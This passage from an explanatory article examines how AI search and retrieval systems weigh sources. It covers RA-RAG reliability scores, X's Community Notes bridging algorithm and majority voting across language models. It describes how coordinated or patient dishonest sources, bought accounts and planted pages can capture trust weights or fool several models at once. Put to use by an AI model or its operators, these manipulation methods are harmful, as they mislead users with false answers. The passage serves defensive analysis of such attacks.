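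In one simulation, Hwang and colleagues gave RA-RAG nine sources, some right 90% of the time and others only 10%. Once more than four sources were unreliable, a simple majority vote did much worse, while RA-RAG stayed far more accurate. RA-RAG also doesn't need to consult every source. With 1,000 sources, GPT-4o-mini got 78.0% of questions right using all of them and 76.8% using the four most reliable sources that had relevant content, which cut the text it had to process by 99%.

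Hwang and colleagues also estimated the reliability of two politicians and a breaking-news account on X by checking their claims against Google News. The table compares these estimates with the share of claims that fact-checkers or the researchers judged true.

| Source | Claims | Estimated reliability | Share judged true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 388 | 0.175 | 0.165 |
| Politician B | 104 | 0.539 | 0.606 |
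| X account | 244 | 0.660 | 0.738 |

The estimates are close, but these were favourable cases because journalists write a lot about politicians' claims, and some of the articles that Google News returned may have reported the fact-checkers' verdicts. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that the method is hard to use on specialised subjects, where there is little to compare a claim with. Experimental peptides are one such subject.

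Coordinated sources can cause the method to favor them over honest ones. If three of five sources always give the same false answers and the other two always give the true ones, every false answer wins the first vote by 3 to 2. The system then gives the three dishonest sources a reliability of 1 and a weight of 4, and the two honest sources a reliability of 0 and a weight of −1. Further rounds can't correct this, because the false answers now win by even more. The bad sources in the nine-source simulation were usually wrong, but they hadn't agreed in advance on the same false answers.

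A more patient group wouldn't need a majority. Its members could answer ordinary questions correctly until they had high weights, then all recommend the same product. Sellers already prepare Reddit accounts in much the same way to get past moderators. Hwang and colleagues mention the related risk that someone could take over a reliable account and spread false information before the system updates its weights.

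### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes, X's system for adding context to misleading posts, tries to solve this problem by considering which users agree as well as how many. Users propose notes, and others rate them as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). A note needs support from people who have disagreed about other notes.

The algorithm explains each rating as a sum of four parts:

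rating ≈ overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The software infers each person's viewpoint from the ratings alone. It finds the numbers that best reproduce all the ratings, so people who tend to like the same notes end up with similar viewpoints. A note's helpfulness score is the part of its ratings that leniency and shared viewpoint don't explain. X displays a note only if that score is above 0.40. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a further condition, that the note's viewpoint must lie between −0.5 and 0.5.

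As an example, assume an overall average of 0.17 and equally lenient raters. Suppose 190 people with a viewpoint of 0.5 rate a note helpful, and 10 people with a viewpoint of −0.5 rate it unhelpful. The note would have 95% support in an ordinary vote. But a helpfulness of 0.33 and a note viewpoint of 1 reproduce every rating exactly, since 0.17 + 0.33 + 0.5 is 1 and 0.17 + 0.33 − 0.5 is 0. That helpfulness is below 0.40, and adding a thousand supporters from the same side wouldn't change it. If the 10 opponents had also rated the note helpful, its helpfulness would have been 0.83.

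Published notes seem fairly accurate. Truong and colleagues cite early research in which community fact-checkers were about as accurate as professionals. But by the figures they cite, X published only 8.3% of the notes proposed between January 2021 and January 2025, after an average delay of 26 hours. Another study they cite found that 74% of misleading posts with accurate notes never displayed them. A search system that accepted only claims with this kind of support could not answer most questions.

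### Coordinated raters on Community Notes

Truong and colleagues ran X's published algorithm on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters, because in a simulation they could know which notes were really helpful. Even when all the raters were honest, more than 40% of the helpful notes went unpublished in most conditions.

They then added dishonest raters who marked down helpful notes from one political side. When these made up about 20% of all raters, the algorithm published none of the targeted notes, while other notes were unaffected. Suppressing 90% of the targeted notes took between 5% and 19% of raters, depending on how polarised the honest raters were and how they chose which notes to rate. X's data included about 1.15 million raters, so 5% would be roughly 58,000 accounts. That many would be needed to suppress a whole category of notes, but a group targeting a single note would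 have to compete only with the other people who rate it.

Coordinated raters can also promote a bad note. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) used real ratings from X to study notes with at least ten ratings and a helpfulness score below the median. They calculated that fewer than ten extra ratings per note could push up to 10.7% of these notes over the display threshold, if the ratings came from accounts that appeared to hold opposing views.

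That figure applies only to the core algorithm. X has other safeguards, such as a check for groups of accounts that rate together, and Selvam and colleagues say it has since added measures against this kind of manipulation. Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes, so they know the system well but have an interest in presenting the problem as manageable. Still, the result shows that requiring agreement between opposing sides isn't enough if one group can imitate both.

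RobustRAG, ReliabilityRAG and RA-RAG don't use this rule, and adding it would require data they don't have on how each person rated many different items. X publishes its ratings, but a Reddit thread shows only a total score for each comment. Reddit has the individual votes, so it could calculate how much each comment appeals to people who usually vote differently and supply that score to Google and OpenAI along with the posts. This might help with a disputed claim about a drug, but it would need safeguards against bought accounts from the start.

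### Asking several models

If one model can't judge its sources reliably, a developer might ask several models and take the most common answer. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues tested this in *Consensus is Not Verification* (2026) with five open models, the largest about 60 times the size of the smallest. They asked each model every question 25 times, with enough randomness for its answers to vary, and also pooled the answers from all five models to get 125 votes per question.

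All the questions had two possible answers. There were 100 each on factual knowledge (from BoolQ), common sense (from Com2Sense) and events after the models' training data ended, plus 35 expert-level problems from Humanity's Last Exam. The table compares the average accuracy of a single answer with the accuracy of a majority vote among 25 answers from the same model.

| Test | GPT-OSS-120B, single answer | GPT-OSS-120B, majority | Qwen3-235B, single answer | Qwen3-235B, majority |
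|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 80.1% | 80.0% | 69.9% | 69.9% |
| Com2Sense | 65.0% | 41.2% | 75.6% | 77.1% |
| Future events | 49.3% | 45.4% | 51.8% | 52.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.7% | 8.7% | 21.4% | 20.2% |

Pooling the five models' answers didn't consistently help either. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also tried giving confident answers more weight and picking whichever answer was more popular than the models predicted. Each method helped on some tests and hurt on others.

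Shared errors are the main explanation. When several models got the same problem wrong on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. Some pairs of models even agreed more often than chance when they were given a string of random characters and told to choose A, B, C or D. Their agreement reached 0.35, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the models' errors on real questions had a correlation of 0.35, five models would provide only about as much evidence as two independent ones.

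Some of the numbers should be read with caution. Humanity's Last Exam deliberately kept questions that leading models had failed, which helps explain why accuracy was far below the 50% expected from guessing. No method of counting votes can predict the future if none of the voters knows anything useful.

GPT-OSS-120B's drop on Com2Sense is also surprisingly large. Its single answers averaged 65.0% accuracy, but the majority answer was right on only 41.2% of questions, so the model must have been right about 40% of the time on the questions that the majority got wrong. With votes that close, the majority answer should often change from one set of 25 answers to another. Yet across the tests, it changed in only 2.9% of cases when the researchers altered the amount of randomness.

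Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested models without web search and suggest that retrieval could supply the outside check that voting lacks. This would work only if the retrieved pages are reliable, because models that read the same planted page can end up sharing another error. In a vote on the hot-dog ranking, for example, Google's systems and ChatGPT would have outvoted Claude, which wasn't fooled.

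### Counting separate contributors

All of these methods count something, whether passages, documents, websites, accounts or models. They work as intended only if each item comes from a separate contributor. For example, RobustRAG's rule limits what k passages can do, but one seller may have written all k. If one person controls two of the eight passages in the earlier example, they can turn a 6 to 2 majority into a tie.

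Honest copying has the same effect. A vote among the news articles about the glue answer would have been nearly unanimous on how much glue to use, because they all took the figure from one Reddit comment.

Hwang and colleagues let each developer decide what counts as a source, which could be a single social media account or a whole news website. Neither choice is safe, because counting each account as a source lets a seller buy extra votes cheaply, and counting each website gives the Pravda network's 150 sites 150 votes but all of Reddit's users together only one.

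Software can look for signs that sources aren't independent, such as copied text, a common owner or accounts that repeatedly vote together. Developers can then count those sources as one, but a careful group will avoid leaving such signs. Even if a different person runs each account, ten people paid by an agency to recommend the same peptide would count as ten contributors.
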